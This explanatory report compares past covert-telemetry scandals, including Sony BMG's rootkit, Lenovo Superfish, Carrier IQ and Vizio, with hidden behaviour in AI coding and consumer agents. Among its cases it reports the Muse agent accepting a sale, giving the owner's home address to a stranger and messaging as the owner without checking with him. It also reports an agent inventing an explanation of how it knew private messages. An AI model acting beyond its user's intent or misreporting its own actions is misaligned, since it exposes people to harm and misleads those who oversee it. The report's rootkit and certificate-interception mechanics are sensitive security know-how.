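# What past covert software telemetry scandals predict about trust in AI developers

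## What counts as concealed software behaviour?

From April 2007 to January 2008, the American retailer Sears offered some visitors to its websites ten dollars to join an online "community" and install a program that would track their "online browsing". The program reported nearly everything its users did on the internet, including the text of bank statements, drug prescription records and library loans. According to the *Complaint* (2009) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, Sears had described the monitoring, but the description began around the 75th line of a licence shown in a window ten lines high.

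Sears was not the first company caught hiding what its software did. Since 2005, researchers, journalists and regulators have caught companies selling music CDs that hid their own copy protection, laptops with preinstalled adware, televisions that reported what their owners watched, and diesel cars whose engine software recognised an emissions test. In 2026, researchers also found unannounced behaviour in AI coding tools. These are all examples of concealed behaviour, which is anything a product does that matters to its user and that the maker hides or leaves out of any notice the user would see. Deciding what matters takes judgement, since any program does thousands of unannounced things that users don't want to hear about. The FTC asked whether the missing facts would matter to a consumer deciding whether to install the software, and that test works well enough here.

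Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the maker tell the user?
2. Did the notice stand where a user would see it?
3. Could the user refuse?
4. Did the maker disguise the behaviour against inspection?

Take an invented note-taking program, Jotter. On its first start it shows a screen explaining that after a crash it can send its maker the version number, the operating system and the place in the code where it failed. Below are two buttons, "Send" and "Don't send", and Jotter works the same whichever one the user presses. Each report lies in a folder as readable text before it goes out, to an address that bears the maker's name. That is ordinary crash reporting, and it passes on all four counts. (It would stop passing if the report took along whatever note happened to be open and the screen left that out.)

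Now suppose that clause 31 of Jotter's licence lets the maker "process content to improve its services", and that the program uploads the title of every note under this clause. The maker has technically told the user, but the practice passes no other test. Hardly anyone will read as far as clause 31. No setting stops the upload, and the titles are scrambled and sent inside the daily check for updates, where a customer monitoring the connection would mistake them for routine traffic.

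Real products seldom fail so thoroughly. The Sears program appeared in the Windows program menu and in the list of running processes, and users could remove it in the usual way. They could also decline it, since the agreement box was unticked by default. Almost its only fault was the placement of the notice, but that also undermined the option to decline, because a user can't meaningfully refuse to have her bank statements copied if she thinks the offer concerns "online browsing". Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, meaning an AI system that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine. The version that the programmer thereallo (2026) took apart had nearly the opposite fault. It flagged certain third-party gateways by altering the apostrophe and the date format in an ordinary-looking sentence, and its code stored the list of gateways in scrambled form. Very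 little information left the machine this way, and thereallo thought the feature was a strange thing to disguise but not malicious.

The FTC has partly defined what it means for users to "see" and "refuse" tracking, in its orders against Sears. The *Decision and Order* (2009) required Sears to put any future notice of tracking on its own screen, before the licence, in understandable language and in a form the user could not avoid. Users had to consent through a button that Sears had not selected in advance. In February 2018, the *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* exempted software that collects only its own configuration, whether it works as represented, and how people use the program itself. The FTC reasoned that a prominent warning about expected collection, such as a shopping app remembering what is in the basket, burdens the company and may lead customers to suspect something unusual.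 Consumers Union and two other groups objected that "use of the program itself" was too broad and asked for a limit to data necessary for what the customer had requested. The FTC declined because that limit would have required special consent even for product recommendations based on past shopping in the app, but it insisted that tracking across other apps stayed outside the exemption. The order binds only Sears, but it is a useful official attempt to distinguish routine reporting from collection that needs a warning.

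### Telemetry, clients and server-side flags

Most of what the FTC exempted is telemetry, a neutral term for data about a device or its use that software sends back to its maker. The makers of the code editor Zed, for instance, divide their telemetry by where it originates. Usage counts and crash reports come from the client, the part of the product that runs on the user's machine, and users can switch them off. Other data is generated on the makers' servers when someone uses a hosted feature such as AI assistance, and those features do not work without it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code listed speed, reliability and usage figures going to one outside service and error logs going to another, each with its own off switch, and stated that the usage logging included no code or file paths. The May 2026 version has a diagram that separates required connections from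 optional ones. Such disclosure clearly informs users and lets them refuse. It is less certain that people see it, because it is on a documentation page, though programmers probably read those more often than shoppers read licences.

The split between client and server matters because a machine's owner can examine the client and watch what it sends, but can't examine the server. A server-side flag blurs this split because it is a setting on the maker's servers that changes what installed software does without an update. Engineers routinely use flags for legitimate reasons, such as trying a feature on a few customers first or turning off a broken feature.

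In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), was uploading users' whole repositories (a project's files and their history). The Hacker News (2026) reported that turning off the "Improve the model" option did not stop the uploads, and that the company's server kept sending the client a flag that read "trace_upload_enabled: true". The option only controlled whether the company could train on the data, although most users would have expected it to keep their code from leaving the machine.

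After the finding became public, the researcher ran the same version again. According to the security vendor Penligent, the server returned a new flag disabling the upload, and the researcher no longer saw the repository being sent, although the program on the computer had not changed. This kind of remote change can help customers quickly, but it also means that inspecting a program once does not establish what it will do later, and may not establish what it does for other customers. Penligent cautioned that the tests did not prove that every account had received the same configuration.

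### What an AI agent can reach

An AI agent acts for its user by reading files, running commands, or using websites and accounts. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The work can therefore continue while the user does something else.

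What the agent can do depends on what the user has connected. According to its documentation, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build* can edit files, execute shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), search the web and manage long-running tasks. Consumer agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both new in the autumn of 2026, run on cloud computers and use the mail, messaging, shopping and payment accounts that their users link to them. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing access later does not undo what it has already seen.

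Some of these permissions are very broad. On a Mac, Full Disk Access alone opens system files, mail, messages and browsing history (Bloomberg, *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents*, 2026). Apple announced in October 2026 that apps would in future get it only through "very explicit user action", but Pogorelec (*Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, 2026) found no date or details of how the controls would work. Apple described the permission as being for backup programs. Voorhees (*Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, 2026) thought Apple's worry about agents was well founded, but called that description nonsense because he had granted the permission on his own MacBook to launchers, a newsreader and a football game. His list suggests that people grant it fairly freely.

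In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that within a day the agent had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address, and that when the buyer arrived late at night, the agent messaged him from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew none of this. He later traced the disclosure of his address to "always allow" permissions he had granted at the start, believing Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his details.

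This was probably not concealed behaviour. Robb had agreed to the software's request, though he misjudged how much he was agreeing to, and nothing suggests the request was disguised. Muse also seemingly suggested to another buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged as an error. The episode still bears on concealment because an undisclosed function in an agent like this would already have a home address, a message account and the authority to make deals, whereas the Sears program could only monitor its users.

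Agents also make the FTC's line between expected and unexpected collection harder to draw. Data about "use of the program itself" covers little in a shopping program, but it could cover nearly everything when people use an agent by letting it read their files and mail.

The four questions have a gap here too, because they concern only the user. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reported that a Meta employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The sister had presumably not agreed to this, even if the employee had.

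### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what users believe about a developer and how they act on that belief, while trustworthiness is how the developer behaves, including when nobody is looking. People often confuse the two, but users can trust a developer who is untrustworthy or distrust one who is trustworthy. Many of the people who installed the Sears program must have trusted Sears when, on the FTC's account, they should not have.

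Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported in September 2026 that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta replied that this could happen only if a user had switched on both Full Disk Access and a separate connector for messages. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested this by adding code to his own Mac app. The operating system blocked the app from reading the message database. When he tried going through a second program that did have access, an on-screen warning appeared that Aten would have been unlikely to miss. Reece was fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, and equally confident that no technical evidence would reassure people, because of Meta's "long history of other privacy violations".

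His test covered the message database, not the notifications Aten had complained about, and Reece admitted that nobody could now reconstruct what had happened on Aten's machine. Aten also had an explanation from Muse itself, which attributed its knowledge to his notifications, but Reece concluded that the agent had made this up. Older software could not have caused this confusion. A user can ask an agent what it has been doing and get a fluent answer, but that answer is poor evidence about the agent and no evidence about the company's intentions.

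People's beliefs and conduct can also differ. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after the stranger's visit, but he told Grantham-Philips that he expected such agents to improve and would consider turning it back on. He had also begun testing a rival company's agent. He would therefore appear wary in an opinion survey but still interested in using an agent in a count of active users.

### What the cases can predict

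Comparing enough past scandals can show what usually happens on four points: who discovers the concealment, how the company responds, what sanction follows, and whether users leave. The Sears case covers the first three. Ben Edelman, then a professor at Harvard Business School, reported on the software the year before the FTC made its complaint public, according to the trade publication MediaPost. Sears settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the settlement required it to destroy the data and accept a twenty-year order. The Grok Build case looks broadly similar on the first two points. An outside researcher found the uploads, and the company promised to delete what it had collected, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company also opened the program's code, in which Willison (2026) found remnants of the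 upload function, apparently disabled.

All such expectations concern what follows once a concealment has come to light. They do not show how likely a given company is to be hiding something now. Estimating that would require a count of all the companies that hid something, including those never caught, and of all the companies that did not. No one has that count. The expectation that an outsider will find the next concealment could be sound even in a year when no AI developer is concealing anything.

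The number of cases is also small. Suppose outsiders made the discovery in all ten of ten cases. If the true rate were only 74 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so even a perfect record leaves room for many exceptions. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one pool, which a music CD, a television and a diesel engine are not. However, a pattern that recurs in such different products is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one industry, and more likely to carry over to AI agents.

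## How did Sony BMG and Lenovo hide software on customers' computers?

In 2005 the record label Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. Some discs carried XCP, made by the English company First 4 Internet, and others carried MediaMax, made by SunnComm. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), by the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten, analyzes both systems and reports that XCP shipped on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on 37 Sony BMG titles and over 20 million discs. (DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's term for copy protection.) XCP caused the scandal because it hid itself, but MediaMax was worse in one respect, since it installed itself even on the computers of people who had refused it.

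### XCP and the "$sys$" files

Both systems relied on autorun, a Windows feature that looked for a command file on any newly inserted disc and ran whatever program the file named. Holding down the Shift key prevented this, but hardly anyone would think to do that for a music CD.

When a customer inserted an XCP disc, autorun started an installer that showed a licence agreement. While she read it, the installer checked her running programs against a list of nearly 200 copying tools. If it found one, it displayed a message telling her to close it, then ejected the disc after a 30-second countdown. It also ejected the disc if she declined the licence. If she accepted, it installed drivers, programs that sit between Windows and a piece of hardware, which monitored the CD drive from then on. Whenever an ordinary program tried to read the music on an XCP disc, the drivers replaced the music with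 random noise. Only a player included on the disc could read the real sound, and it would typically burn at most three copies.

To keep customers from finding and removing the drivers, XCP also installed a rootkit, which is software that alters an operating system to hide files or programs from the user. Intruders use rootkits to stay unnoticed on a machine they have broken into. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Christian Science Monitor that the licence covered the copy protection but did not mention a rootkit (*Sony aims at pirates*).

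When a Windows program needs a list of files, it requests one from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel uses a table to find which of its functions handles the request. XCP's driver, Aries.sys, changed entries in this table so that requests to list files, running programs or registry keys (stored settings) went to Aries.sys first. It fetched the true list, deleted every item whose name began with "$sys$" and returned the rest. First 4 Internet had given that prefix to XCP's main folder and most of its components. Aries.sys returned the full list to any program whose own name began with "$sys$", so the parts of XCP could still find one another.

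Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert in Texas, found the rootkit on his own computer in late October 2005 while testing a rootkit detector he had co-written. He published his account on 31 October, and Hettinga (2005), in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, forwarded it to a cryptography mailing list that evening. The detector had reported a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden program. Russinovich inspected the kernel's table and found entries that pointed to Aries.sys. To test whether the "$sys$" prefix hid files, he named a copy of Notepad "$sys$notepad.exe" and saw it disappear. After disabling the cloaking, he found First 4 Internet's name in the files and remembered buying a Van Zant brothers CD that allowed only three copies. When he played it, one of the previously hidden programs became active. Its makers had registered it with Windows as the "Plug and Play Device Manager", which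 he thought was an obvious attempt to pass it off as part of the system.

Removing XCP was harder. It did not appear in the Windows list of removable programs, and Russinovich found no uninstaller on the disc or on First 4 Internet's website. When he deleted the files by hand, his CD drive stopped working, because Windows will not start a device if a driver registered for it is missing. He knew how to repair this, but he expected that most people who found the files would do the obvious thing, delete them, and cripple their computers.

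The Notepad test also shows why XCP endangered people who had no interest in copying music. Aries.sys checked only the name, so any malicious program could hide by adopting the prefix, and one tried within days. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007), a study by two Berkeley legal scholars, describes a Trojan horse that arrived by spam email, tried to hide behind XCP and let a remote attacker download, delete and run files.

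Russinovich thought the press was making too much of malware that hid behind XCP's rootkit, since it could have installed a rootkit of its own. Halderman and Felten replied in effect that installing a kernel-level rootkit requires administrator rights, and that malware without those rights could use XCP's. Russinovich had already written that a virus without them could still install a weaker rootkit. So XCP did real but limited harm by hiding some malware better than it could have hidden itself. He thought the more general danger was that nobody can repair, update or remove software they can't see. His tests showed that Aries.sys could crash Windows if a program passed it invalid data, and the computer's owner would have had no way to trace the crash to a music CD.

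### MediaMax after a refusal

MediaMax had no rootkit, but its installer copied a driver into the Windows folder and started it before showing the licence. Version 5 also copied almost twelve megabytes of other files before the licence appeared. If the customer declined, the driver kept running until she shut the computer down, and it stayed on the disk permanently. Windows would not start it again at first, but if she later inserted another MediaMax disc, the installer could set the driver to start every time the computer did, even though she had never accepted the licence.

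Halderman and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm intended this last step or had failed to test for it, but they had no doubt that the installation before consent was deliberate.

The files also created a security hole. Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of the security firm iSEC Partners discovered that the installer let any user modify MediaMax's programs. A guest could replace one with malicious code, which would run the next time somebody played a protected disc, probably with almost complete control of the system. People who had declined the licence would have assumed they were safe. Sony BMG's first patch could also trigger the planted code, because it loaded one of the exposed files to check that file's version.

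### What the players reported, and how the uninstaller failed

Whenever a customer inserted a protected disc, both players contacted a server to fetch pictures or banners and sent it a code for the album. XCP's requests went to Sony and MediaMax's to SunnComm, and each company could record which album someone was playing, when, and from which internet address. The requests revealed little compared with the bank statements and prescriptions that the Sears program collected. But the licences stated that the software gathered no information about the user, and Mulligan and Perzanowski note that Sony BMG and SunnComm said the same on their websites and in the press.

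Russinovich disproved this claim for XCP by recording the player's network traffic. In follow-up posts, including *Premature Victory Declaration?*, he also printed First 4 Internet's answer that the communication was "one-way" because the player only retrieved a banner. He pointed out that Sony's server could log every request it received. He doubted that Sony was using the data, but nobody outside Sony could check.

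To remove XCP, a customer had to find a form on Sony BMG's support site and give an email address. After receiving a case number, she had to install a small program from a second page, submit a second request and wait for a link by email. The link expired after a week and worked only on the computer she had used to make the request. Russinovich wrote that he had analysed virulent spyware that was easier to uninstall.

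The small program was an ActiveX control, a component that web pages can send commands to once it is on a computer. One command downloaded a file from a given web address and ran the code inside without checking who had written it. The control remained after XCP was gone, so customers who had removed the rootkit were open to attack from any web page they visited. The programmer Matti Nikki first noticed the suspicious commands and showed that a web page could use them to restart a visitor's computer. Halderman and Felten then worked out the file format the control expected and built a harmless page that installed and ran their own code with no warning from the browser. The MediaMax uninstaller had nearly the same flaw.

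An ordinary downloadable uninstaller would have avoided this. Halderman and Felten conjectured that both vendors preferred the web method because it let them alter or cancel the uninstaller later. Their guess fits the customised links and the requirement that customers apply twice.

### Sony BMG's six weeks

Sony BMG had been shipping XCP discs since about April 2005. On 4 October, the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure told Sony BMG about the rootkit. Thomas Hesse, who ran the label's global digital business, later called the alert a "routine matter" that had not suggested anything harmful. Mulligan and Perzanowski report that, by F-Secure's account, the antivirus company then explained the risk and found that Sony BMG wanted to keep the problem quiet. The day after Russinovich's post, FitzGerald (2005) told a security mailing list that some researchers had heard about the rootkit "a week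 or so back" but were honour-bound not to go public.

Sony BMG first responded publicly within days of the post by releasing a patch that removed the cloak but left the copy protection in place. On the download page, the company stated that the rootkit posed no security risk. It had told the press about the patch, but Russinovich could find no link to it on the label's main website. On 4 November Hesse told National Public Radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is, so why should they care".

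After malware began using the prefix, Sony BMG said on Friday 11 November that it would "temporarily" stop making XCP discs, but those already in the shops remained on sale. In the middle of the following week, after the security hole in its uninstaller became public, it announced a recall and withdrew the uninstaller. The recall covered 4.7 million discs, roughly 2.1 million of which had already been sold. About two weeks later Russinovich reported that the discs were still on sale in Austin, Philadelphia, Chicago and New York, that many shop assistants had never heard of a recall, and that the replacement uninstaller had not appeared. Sony BMG stopped producing MediaMax discs in December but never officially recalled them.

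The recall came about six weeks after F-Secure's warning. Sony BMG made no visible change in the first four weeks, when only specialists knew about the software, and reversed course in the two weeks after Russinovich published his findings.

### Superfish and its root certificate

From August 2014, Lenovo sold some consumer laptops in the United States with an advertising program called VisualDiscovery already installed. The program is usually called Superfish, after the Californian firm that made it. If a shopper moved her cursor over a picture of an owl pendant, a pop-up offered similar pendants from Superfish's retail partners. The fullest account of how the program worked is the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc.*, a case settled in 2017.

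To add advertisements to a page, a program has to read and alter the page, and encryption exists partly to prevent that. On an encrypted connection, a website proves its identity with a certificate that someone the computer trusts has signed. A root certificate is a file that tells the computer whose word to accept on this. VisualDiscovery added a root certificate in Superfish's own name to the ones Windows already held. After that, a visit to a bank's website went like this:

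1. The browser asked for the bank's site. VisualDiscovery, running on the laptop as a proxy (a go-between for network traffic), took the request and connected to the bank itself.
2. It decrypted the bank's reply and made a new certificate in the bank's name, signed with Superfish's private key.
3. The browser checked the signature, found Superfish's root certificate on the laptop and accepted the connection as genuine.
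4. VisualDiscovery encrypted the page again and passed it to the browser. On a shopping site it could add its pop-ups first.

The program could therefore read passwords, medical information and email. It sent Superfish only a smaller set of data, including the addresses of the pages the customer visited, the text beside pictures on shopping sites and a unique number for the laptop. But the FTC noted that Superfish could have collected more at any time.

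The private key was the weak point, because anyone who holds it can sign certificates that a computer with the matching root certificate will accept. VisualDiscovery signed certificates on the laptop, so the key had to be stored there, and Superfish had put the same key on every machine, under the same password. An attacker who extracted it from one laptop could forge a certificate for any bank or email service, and all the other affected laptops would accept it without a warning. If each machine had had its own key, a stolen key would have worked only against the laptop it came from.

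VisualDiscovery had another security hole, which an attacker could exploit without the key. It did not adequately check the certificates it was replacing, so it could replace an impostor's invalid certificate with one that looked valid.

Robert Graham of the firm Errata Security extracted the key on 19 February 2015. According to *The ghetto way of extracting the private key of superfish*, he deliberately infected a machine, saved the contents of the program's memory and searched them for readable text. He found the key and its password, "komodia", the name of the company whose interception tool Superfish had licensed. In Errata Security's *Exploiting the Superfish certificate* (2015), Graham wrote that the whole job took about three hours. The FTC put cracking the password at under an hour. Graham needed about three more hours to build a fake Wi-Fi hotspot from a 35-dollar computer and use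 it to intercept a victim's encrypted traffic.

Unlike First 4 Internet, Lenovo did not cloak its program. Customers could find and uninstall it in the Control Panel, although it had no icon and did not appear in the Start menu's list of programs. Lenovo's larger failure was in notifying customers. It told them nothing about the program before the sale. On their first visit to a shopping site, they saw a single pop-up about discovering "visually similar products", with a small opt-out link at the bottom, and closing the window counted as consent. Neither the pop-up nor the licence and privacy policy behind it disclosed the interception. Opting out stopped the advertisements but not the interception, much as Grok Build's "Improve the model" option did not stop the uploads. The US government's alert, CISA's *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, warned on 20 February that even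 uninstalling the program left the root certificate behind.

### Lenovo's changing statements

Lenovo first dealt with the program as an annoyance. A forum post that *Lenovo Superfish fiasco* (2015) reproduces gave "browser pop up behavior" as a reason for removing it temporarily and did not mention security. In January 2015 Lenovo ordered the preloading to stop, and Superfish shut down the servers behind the advertisements. News of the root certificate spread on the night of Wednesday 18 February. Over the next few days the company's position changed repeatedly:

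- On 19 February Lenovo announced that it had investigated thoroughly and found no "evidence to substantiate security concerns", in the words that WRAL TechWire (2015) reported. Within hours it had quietly removed that sentence, according to Techdirt (2015). A later statement with the same date apologised for "causing any concern".
- On 20 February it rated the severity of the problem "High" in a security advisory, Lenovo's *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), and released an automatic removal tool. Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec began removing the program through their own security software.
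- On 21 February Graham published his hotspot instructions. Tom's Guide's *Lenovo Releases Superfish Removal Tool* quotes him as saying that they refuted a claim by Lenovo's technology chief, Peter Hortensius, that the danger was theoretical.
- On 23 February Lenovo (2015) published a letter in which Hortensius apologised again. Just over a week after the news broke, the company promised to cut its preloaded software and to publish a list of whatever remained.

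Lenovo responded faster than Sony BMG, and its removal tool seems to have worked. It also released the tool's source code. However, its early assurances were misleading. Lenovo had told customers that the January shutdown "disables Superfish for all products in market", but switching off a server could not remove a root certificate from a laptop. Lenovo's account of the dates also changed. Windows Central's *Lenovo says it will cease preloading Superfish adware on its notebooks* reports that Lenovo first described a "short window between October and December", while the advisory gave September 2014 to February 2015. The FTC found affected laptops in shops as late as June.

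The hardest of Lenovo's statements to accept is one from 20 February, quoted in Engadget's *How could Lenovo miss its Superfish security hole?* (2015): "we did not know about this potential security vulnerability until yesterday". According to the FTC, a security researcher had told Lenovo in September 2014 about problems with the way the program handled encrypted sites. In December the company began installing a second version that left encrypted sites alone and had no root certificate. It did not update the laptops it had already sold, and it kept shipping others with the original version. More than 750,000 Americans bought a laptop with one version or the other, and over half of them got the original. The researcher may have complained about something narrower than the shared key, and perhaps nobody at Lenovo grasped how serious it was. But the company had evidently learned enough to change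 the product for new buyers.

### Why the companies did it

According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), the rootkit was originally meant to hide software that stopped listeners from making more than three copies. Halderman and Felten doubt that anyone could have expected this to end file sharing, because a single unprotected copy is enough to supply the whole internet. They think Sony BMG wanted to stop friends from copying each other's music and perhaps to charge extra for uses such as moving songs to an iPod. The vendors also benefited from having their software on more computers, which made it more attractive to other record labels, and as start-ups they had little reputation to lose. These motives explain better than a fear of piracy why MediaMax was installed even after users refused it, and why the software was hard to uninstall.

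It is less clear whether Sony BMG understood what it was distributing. Mulligan and Perzanowski find it more plausible that the label took a calculated risk than that it made a mistake. First 4 Internet had mainly sold filters for pornographic images, and SunnComm had started out providing Elvis impersonators, so a careful customer would have had their products checked. Sony owned half the label and had plenty of engineers who could have examined them. Informed buyers would not pay full price for a disc that did less than a normal one, so the label had to lower the price or obscure what it was selling.

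Mulligan and Perzanowski base their argument on incentives and the label's conduct, not on internal documents. The label's failure to act on F-Secure's warning is strong evidence about October, but the discs had been on sale for six months by then. They acknowledge that the other big labels faced the same buyers and mostly chose milder protection. They attribute the difference to Sony's long habit of aggressively defending its intellectual property, which may be right but is difficult to test.

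Lenovo's motive was advertising revenue, according to bit-tech's *Lenovo admits installing man-in-the-middle adware* (2015). Lenovo maintained that the arrangement was not financially significant and that it had wanted to improve shopping for its users. The FTC traced the security damage to Lenovo's demand that the pop-ups work in every browser, including any that customers installed later. To meet that demand, Superfish licensed the interception tool from Komodia. Superfish warned that antivirus companies might block the resulting software, but Lenovo approved it without asking for more information.

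Nothing suggests that either company wanted to expose its customers to attackers. The exposure was a side effect of the concealment in XCP and of the interception in Superfish, where carelessness with the key made it much worse. Both products could also work without the dangerous part. Sony BMG's patch removed the cloak and left the copy protection working, though customers could then find it and try to delete it. Lenovo's December version still showed pop-ups, but on fewer websites.

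## How did phones, televisions and apps report on their users?

The main complaint about phones, televisions and operating systems was usually the data they sent out, whereas XCP and Superfish drew more criticism for putting customers' computers at risk. Complaints about data are harder to judge because much depends on what left the device and who received it. In the best-known phone case, the researcher who raised the alarm got part of this wrong.

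### Carrier IQ and the text message in the log

In 2011 about 150 million phones, most in the United States, contained software from the Californian company Carrier IQ, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2011). Mobile carriers wanted to learn why calls dropped and batteries drained, so they had phone makers build the software in. That November Trevor Eckhart, a systems administrator in Connecticut, posted *CarrierIQ*, an analysis that described how the software worked and called it a rootkit. At the end of the month he posted a 17-minute video, which had more than 1.7 million views by 8 December.

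The software had three parts. Code written by the phone maker detected an event, such as a dropped call, and passed a report of it (a "metric") to the Carrier IQ program. The program compared the metric with a profile, a set of filtering rules that Carrier IQ wrote to the carrier's specifications. If the metric matched, the program stored it and later uploaded it to the carrier. Carriers could send phones a new profile at any time, so the profile worked much like the server-side flag in Grok Build.

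Much of Eckhart's written analysis proved correct. Carrier IQ's standard version showed a tick in the phone's status bar and offered the user a survey after a dropped call. On HTC phones, both features had been removed and there was no off switch. Samsung phones had an off switch, but it was hard to find. Eckhart pointed out that Sprint could keep collecting data from a phone bought second-hand and used only over Wi-Fi. He also worked out from training materials on Carrier IQ's public website that a carrier's staff could send a profile to an individual subscriber's phone.

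Calling Carrier IQ a "rootkit" was an exaggeration. On an HTC phone it had no menus and ran with the highest privileges, but Eckhart did not show that it tampered with the system's lists of files the way XCP did, and his own scanning app could find it on an ordinary phone.

Carrier IQ took its training materials offline and sent Eckhart a cease-and-desist letter alleging copyright infringement and "false allegations". EFF reported that the company demanded contact details for everyone who had obtained the files from him. It also wanted him to replace his analysis with a company-written statement disavowing his research. On 21 November his lawyer wrote that she had repeatedly asked which of his statements were false and that the company had only repeated the general accusation (EFF, *Carrier IQ's Cease-and-Desist Demand to Trevor Eckhart*, 2011). Two days later Carrier IQ (2011) withdrew the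 demand and apologised. In a press statement the same day, Carrier IQ (2011) insisted that its software "does not record your keystrokes".

The video seemed to refute that. Eckhart sent himself a text message reading "Hello world!", and the words appeared in the phone's system log among lines that mentioned Carrier IQ. Many viewers concluded that the software was copying their messages and sending them to the carrier.

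The security consultant Dan Rosenberg took apart Carrier IQ's program on a Samsung phone and listed every metric that Samsung's code could pass to it (*Dan Rosenberg Gives The Real Story On CarrierIQ*). The list included the phone's location, the web addresses it requested, the names of apps, callers' phone numbers and the keys pressed in the phone dialler. The program could not record keys pressed anywhere else. For a text message, it could receive the length, the other party's number and whether delivery had succeeded, but not the words themselves. Rosenberg had no business relationship with Carrier IQ, though he showed the company his results and it confirmed them.

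CIO's *What's really going on with Carrier IQ on your phone* (2011) explains the video. HTC's programmers had written code that printed incoming messages to the log during the phone's development, and HTC forgot to turn it off before selling the phone. Carrier IQ's program did not read that log.

The CIO article's further claim that the software did exactly what its vendor said was also too strong. Even Rosenberg's list showed that the program could receive keystrokes from the dialler. Soltani (2011), in *Analysis of Carrier IQ Software*, then found that the text of messages left some phones by another route. When an HTC phone's operating system crashed, it sent part of the log to Google for troubleshooting, and Soltani found that this included text messages, dialled digits, secure web addresses and the user's location. Google probably did not know that it was receiving this data. Other apps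 on the phone could read the same log without the permissions normally needed to access messages or location. Soltani put the number of Sprint customers exposed at nearly 1.5 million.

Four days after the CIO article, Carrier IQ disclosed a bug. Threatpost reported that a text message arriving during a call could end up, in encoded form, in the program's record of radio signals between the phone and the tower. AT&T then told Senator Al Franken that some of these messages had reached its servers without its knowledge, and that it did not have the software to decode them. Rosenberg was right about what the code he had examined "cannot" do, but his list had left out metrics from the phone's radio chip, which is probably where these messages got in.

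The carriers' letters to Franken also gave the first clear idea of the scale. According to CIO, Sprint had the software on 26 million phones, about 1.3 million of which were collecting data at any one time. AT&T had it on about 900,000 phones and was collecting data from 575,000. HuffPost's *AT&T, Sprint Say Customers Agreed To Carrier IQ Tracking* reported that both carriers said their privacy policies had told customers about the data collection. AT&T's policy did mention "usage information" from "customer devices", so an attentive reader could have learned that the phone itself was reporting, but not which program did it or how to stop it.

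Eckhart was therefore right that carriers had put a monitoring program on people's phones without properly telling them, and that the text of messages was exposed. But he was wrong about whose code exposed it, so removing Carrier IQ's program would not necessarily have turned off HTC's logging. His overstatement also helped Carrier IQ, which could deny almost truthfully that it logged every message. For a while people argued about keystrokes when they might have argued about consent.

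### How Vizio televisions recognised what was on the screen

In February 2014 the American television maker Vizio began selling sets that tracked what their owners watched, and it also installed the tracking software over the internet on sets it had already sold. The fullest account is the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017), which the agency filed jointly with New Jersey.

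The technique is called automatic content recognition. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, 2024) compares it to Shazam, the app that names a song from a short recording. A Vizio set captured a selection of the pixels on its screen and sent them to Vizio's servers, which matched them against a database of films, programmes and commercials to identify what was playing, second by second. Because the software worked from the picture, it could do this whether the source was a cable box, an aerial, a streaming stick or a DVD. Vizio stated that it captured up to 100 billion data points a day from more than ten million televisions, and it kept them indefinitely.

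Vizio provided the results to other companies for three purposes:

- From May 2014, audience-measurement firms received a permanent number for each television, with a record of what it had shown, when and for how long.
- From May 2015, other firms received the household's internet address as well, so that they could check whether someone who had seen a commercial later visited the advertiser's website.
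- From March 2016, companies could use a household's viewing to aim advertisements at its phones and computers.

Vizio also gave the IP addresses to a data broker, which identified each household and supplied details such as age, income, marital status and home value. Vizio's contracts barred buyers from attaching names.

Owners of the older sets saw a message saying that "Smart Interactivity" was now on and that they could disable it in the settings. The message disappeared after a minute and did not mention viewing data. People who bought new sets from August 2014 onward saw no message. In the settings menu, Vizio described the feature with the words "Enables program offers and suggestions", although most sets had shown no such offers for more than two years. Anyone looking for a switch to turn off tracking would probably have missed it.

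The investigative news organisation ProPublica drew attention to Vizio's collection of viewing data in November 2015. Its report relied largely on Vizio's updated privacy policy and on papers the company had filed the month before to sell shares. Vizio promised investors "highly specific viewing behavior data on a massive scale with great accuracy". Its televisions did not display a notice mentioning viewing data until March 2016, when the FTC was already investigating, and the notice disappeared after 30 seconds.

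When Vizio settled in 2017, it stressed that it had never paired viewing data with names, which seems to be correct. Its general counsel added, in Next TV's *Vizio Settles Smart TV Data Collection Complaint*, that the government had challenged only the use of data "in the 'aggregate'". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that every line of a Vizio report described a single television and that the third programme targeted particular consumers.

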